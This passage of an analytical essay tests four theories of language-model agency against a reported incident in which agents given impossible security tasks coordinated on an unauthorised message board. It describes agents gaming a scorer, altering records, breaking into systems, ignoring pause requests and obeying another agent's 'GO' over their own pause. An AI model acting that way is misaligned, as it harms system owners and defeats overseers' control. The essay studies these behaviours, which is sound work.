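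Both reports describe the agents as believing, hoping and wanting. Rao describes a dispute over the incident, with interpretations ranging from an early machine civilisation to an ordinary security failure. Four general accounts of language models, all older than the incident, offer more precise interpretations.

### Models as a cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models summarise and reorganise what people have written, much as market prices summarise what buyers and sellers know, and that it is a mistake to see them as intelligent agents. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. They say people imagine an agent behind the text because stories have always used invented characters to pass on information. Shalizi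 (2025), a statistician and co-author of the paper, describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

On this account, the agents were recombining what people have written about breaking into computers, organising projects and joining causes. The message board resembled a small bureaucracy, with owners, assignments, holds and vetoes, all of which have human precedents. The account is also a reason to look at the people responsible. OpenAI ran a test with impossible tasks and reduced safeguards, and one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May.

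Farrell and colleagues would expect an intelligent agent to act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence accumulates, and set itself novel goals. The agents did at least some of this. When the virtual machines they worked on kept resetting, they first blamed a shortage of memory. They dropped that idea when other agents reported resets without a shortage, and built an automatic log to collect better data. They also found previously unreported security flaws, which is hard to describe as retrieval. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new, so repeated success there counts against their account.

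The best reply uses their own comparison with markets and bureaucracies. Markets also produce knowledge that no participant had, and bureaucracies pursue policies that none of their members chose, but people don't conclude from this that a market has a mind. A new security flaw may also be a familiar type in a new place, which a system could find by recombining known methods.

Farrell and colleagues allow that future AI systems might be more like intelligent agents. They write that even the newest models that reason step by step regularly start from a conversation with a person, which suggests they would not yet count a model in a harness, trained by reinforcement learning and running for days, as such a system. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as social technology* (2026) also calls it a "category error" to see large models as an early stage of agents with motives of their own. If this rules out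 counting any system built on a language model as an agent, the claim is about classification, and no behaviour could refute it.

### Playing a part

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed a different view in *Role play with large language models* (2023). The training text contains a vast range of characters, and a prompt leads the model to continue as one of them would. Any beliefs or goals belong to the character. The paper compares the model to someone who plays twenty questions without choosing an object in advance. Each answer only has to be consistent with the earlier ones, and if the model generates its final answer again, it may name a different object.

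A model that reads a board full of talk about a "collective", deadlines and sacrifice might continue in the same way. One exchange that OpenAI reports fits this well, because an agent acted more like a subordinate in a story than a system with a settled aim. The agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems outside its task, and it paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on.

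If the goals belong to a role, changing the setting should change them. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 with the harness and system prompt it uses for customers. In its technical report, OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It also changed the harness and prompt together, and the prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, which a system with a stable aim of following instructions would respond to as well.

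The main evidence against role play is that the misconduct began before there was a group to join. According to Wijk and colleagues, many agents discovered the others because they were already looking for a way to cheat. Hundreds of agents with different tasks then behaved similarly for days, which is also evidence against role play because the characters in human writing vary widely.

A defender can answer that later training makes some characters much more likely than others, so the same part keeps appearing. This is plausible, but it weakens the contrast between the part and the actor. If a model plays the same part in every setting that matters, the part is what an engineer needs to understand. Shanahan and colleagues themselves warned that role play becomes dangerous once a model can use tools. An agent that is only playing a deceptive role can still take a user's money or break into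 a company's systems.

### The goal that best explains the behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict much of what it does by attributing them to it. To take what he called the intentional stance, you treat the system as rational, work out what it should believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess program does better by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing its circuits. In 2025, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied interpretationism, the general view that Dennett's account belongs to, to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

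The unsubmitted flag is the best evidence for explaining the agents' behaviour by what they wanted and believed. Someone who knew only how OpenAI's scorer worked would expect an agent with the right flag to submit it. What the agents did makes sense only if they wanted to pass and wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. That belief also explains why they warned newcomers, tried to alter their records and wanted data from Hugging Face.

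Another example is the agent that first thought of collecting reports on the scorer. Near the end of its run, it had prepared a more ambitious experiment on the scoring process. It then estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and that the risk to its own task was above 10%, and it removed the experiment minutes before submitting.

Interpretationism is less useful when agents' choices are too erratic to predict from any stable goal, as some were here. One agent protected its own submission while others gave theirs up, and at least one noted that it had drifted from its original task into work for the swarm. Their goal might have been to pass, to help other agents, or to gain any access that could prove useful. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection to measures of goal-directedness applies here because several goals fit the same behaviour.

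It is also unclear which system had the goal. The 1,200 agents coordinated well enough that people called them a swarm, but they overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. We can therefore predict less of their behavior by ascribing a goal to the whole group than by ascribing goals to individual agents.

Critics have long objected that Dennett's standard is too easy to meet, because even a thermostat would qualify. The usual reply is that attributing wants to a system adds more in some cases than in others. The rule "it switches on below 20 degrees" already predicts what a thermostat does, so saying that it wants a warm room adds nothing. Nobody has a comparably short mechanical rule that predicts the behavior of an agent that hides its own flag from a scorer that doesn't exist.

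### What training rewarded

The fourth account is that training on outcomes produces the persistence that the other three leave unexplained. Nate Soares argued for this in a 2023 essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*. To finish a long task, a system has to keep finding ways around unforeseen obstacles, so training that rewards finished tasks favours systems that behave as if they want the outcome. Ajeya Cotra, one of the incident's investigators, had argued in 2022 that a model trained this way would probably learn to do whatever earned a high score, including deceiving the people who rated it.

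OpenAI's technical report contains some direct evidence. One training task required an agent to set a post on a test website to a particular time, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and earned the reward. Out-of-bounds probing like this and serious cases of agents sharing data through channels that OpenAI hadn't authorised both became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model.

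The pattern of the misconduct also fits. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from that group was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

This evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed, and it has no otherwise identical model trained without them for comparison. An agent stuck on an impossible task also has more time and reason to explore its environment, however it was trained.

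Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) challenges the assumption that a model rewarded for its behaviour will come to want reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, which may leave a model with habits that certain situations trigger. OpenAI explains the message board in a similar way. It had trained models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks the behaviour spread to settings where cooperation wasn't allowed. Some agents also risked their own submissions for others, which doesn't fit well with the idea that each one wanted the highest score for itself.

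Many of those agents, however, believed that they were poisoned and had little to lose, and one called its sacrifice rational for that reason. The agents also thought about the scorer constantly, which we wouldn't expect if they were acting on a set of simple habits. Soares's version holds up better against Turner's criticism than Cotra's does, because it requires only that the system keep steering around obstacles, which the agents did often during the incident.

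### Where the accounts predict different behaviour

Much of this disagreement doesn't affect what we should expect the agents to do next. If a model with working tools plays a part consistently for days, we would predict the same actions as if it had the goal that best explains its behaviour. Farrell and colleagues could accept METR's whole timeline and still call the system a technology. The wording may matter for deciding who is responsible, but nobody could tell from any log which description is correct.

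Role play and outcome training predict different results in some experiments. Suppose researchers gave the research model impossible tasks and no message board, and prompted it to act as a scrupulous tester. If the role determines the goal, the cheating should mostly disappear and not return. If training has made the model persistent, the cheating should return as the run gets longer and honest attempts keep failing. The hundredfold drop that OpenAI found favours role play, provided that it holds over runs lasting several days.

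Changing the training would also test this disagreement. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task or stopping safely. If earlier rewards caused the persistence, models trained this way should cheat less even with the bare prompt from July. Another test would place a model with no reinforcement learning on the same board. If the surrounding text creates the role, that model should join in readily, though clumsily.

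The cultural-technology account's riskiest prediction is about unfamiliar situations. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules it had to discover by acting, already suggest that some systems can build and revise a model of a new environment. Interpretationism predicts less by itself, but it could become much less useful. If trivial changes of wording regularly gave an agent a different aim, ascribing lasting goals to it would no longer help predict its behavior, and role play would describe that behavior better.

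### How much one incident says about frequency

Nearly all of the 1,200 agents on the board ran on one model, and they read one another's messages, so they can't be counted as independent cases. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and most of the transcripts came from a search for those that had used the board, so those transcripts can't show what the other agents did. Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of the agents active on the board joined the attack, but that figure covers 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours there, among others that were looking for ways to cheat.

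OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very long runs and agents that influenced one another. This seems fair for the attack as a whole, but some parts of it were less unusual. OpenAI's agents had been improvising message boards since May, and other companies' agents have done so too. To find out how often ordinary agents go further than this, researchers would have to give many of them impossible tasks under normal safeguards and count how many stop and say the task can't be done.
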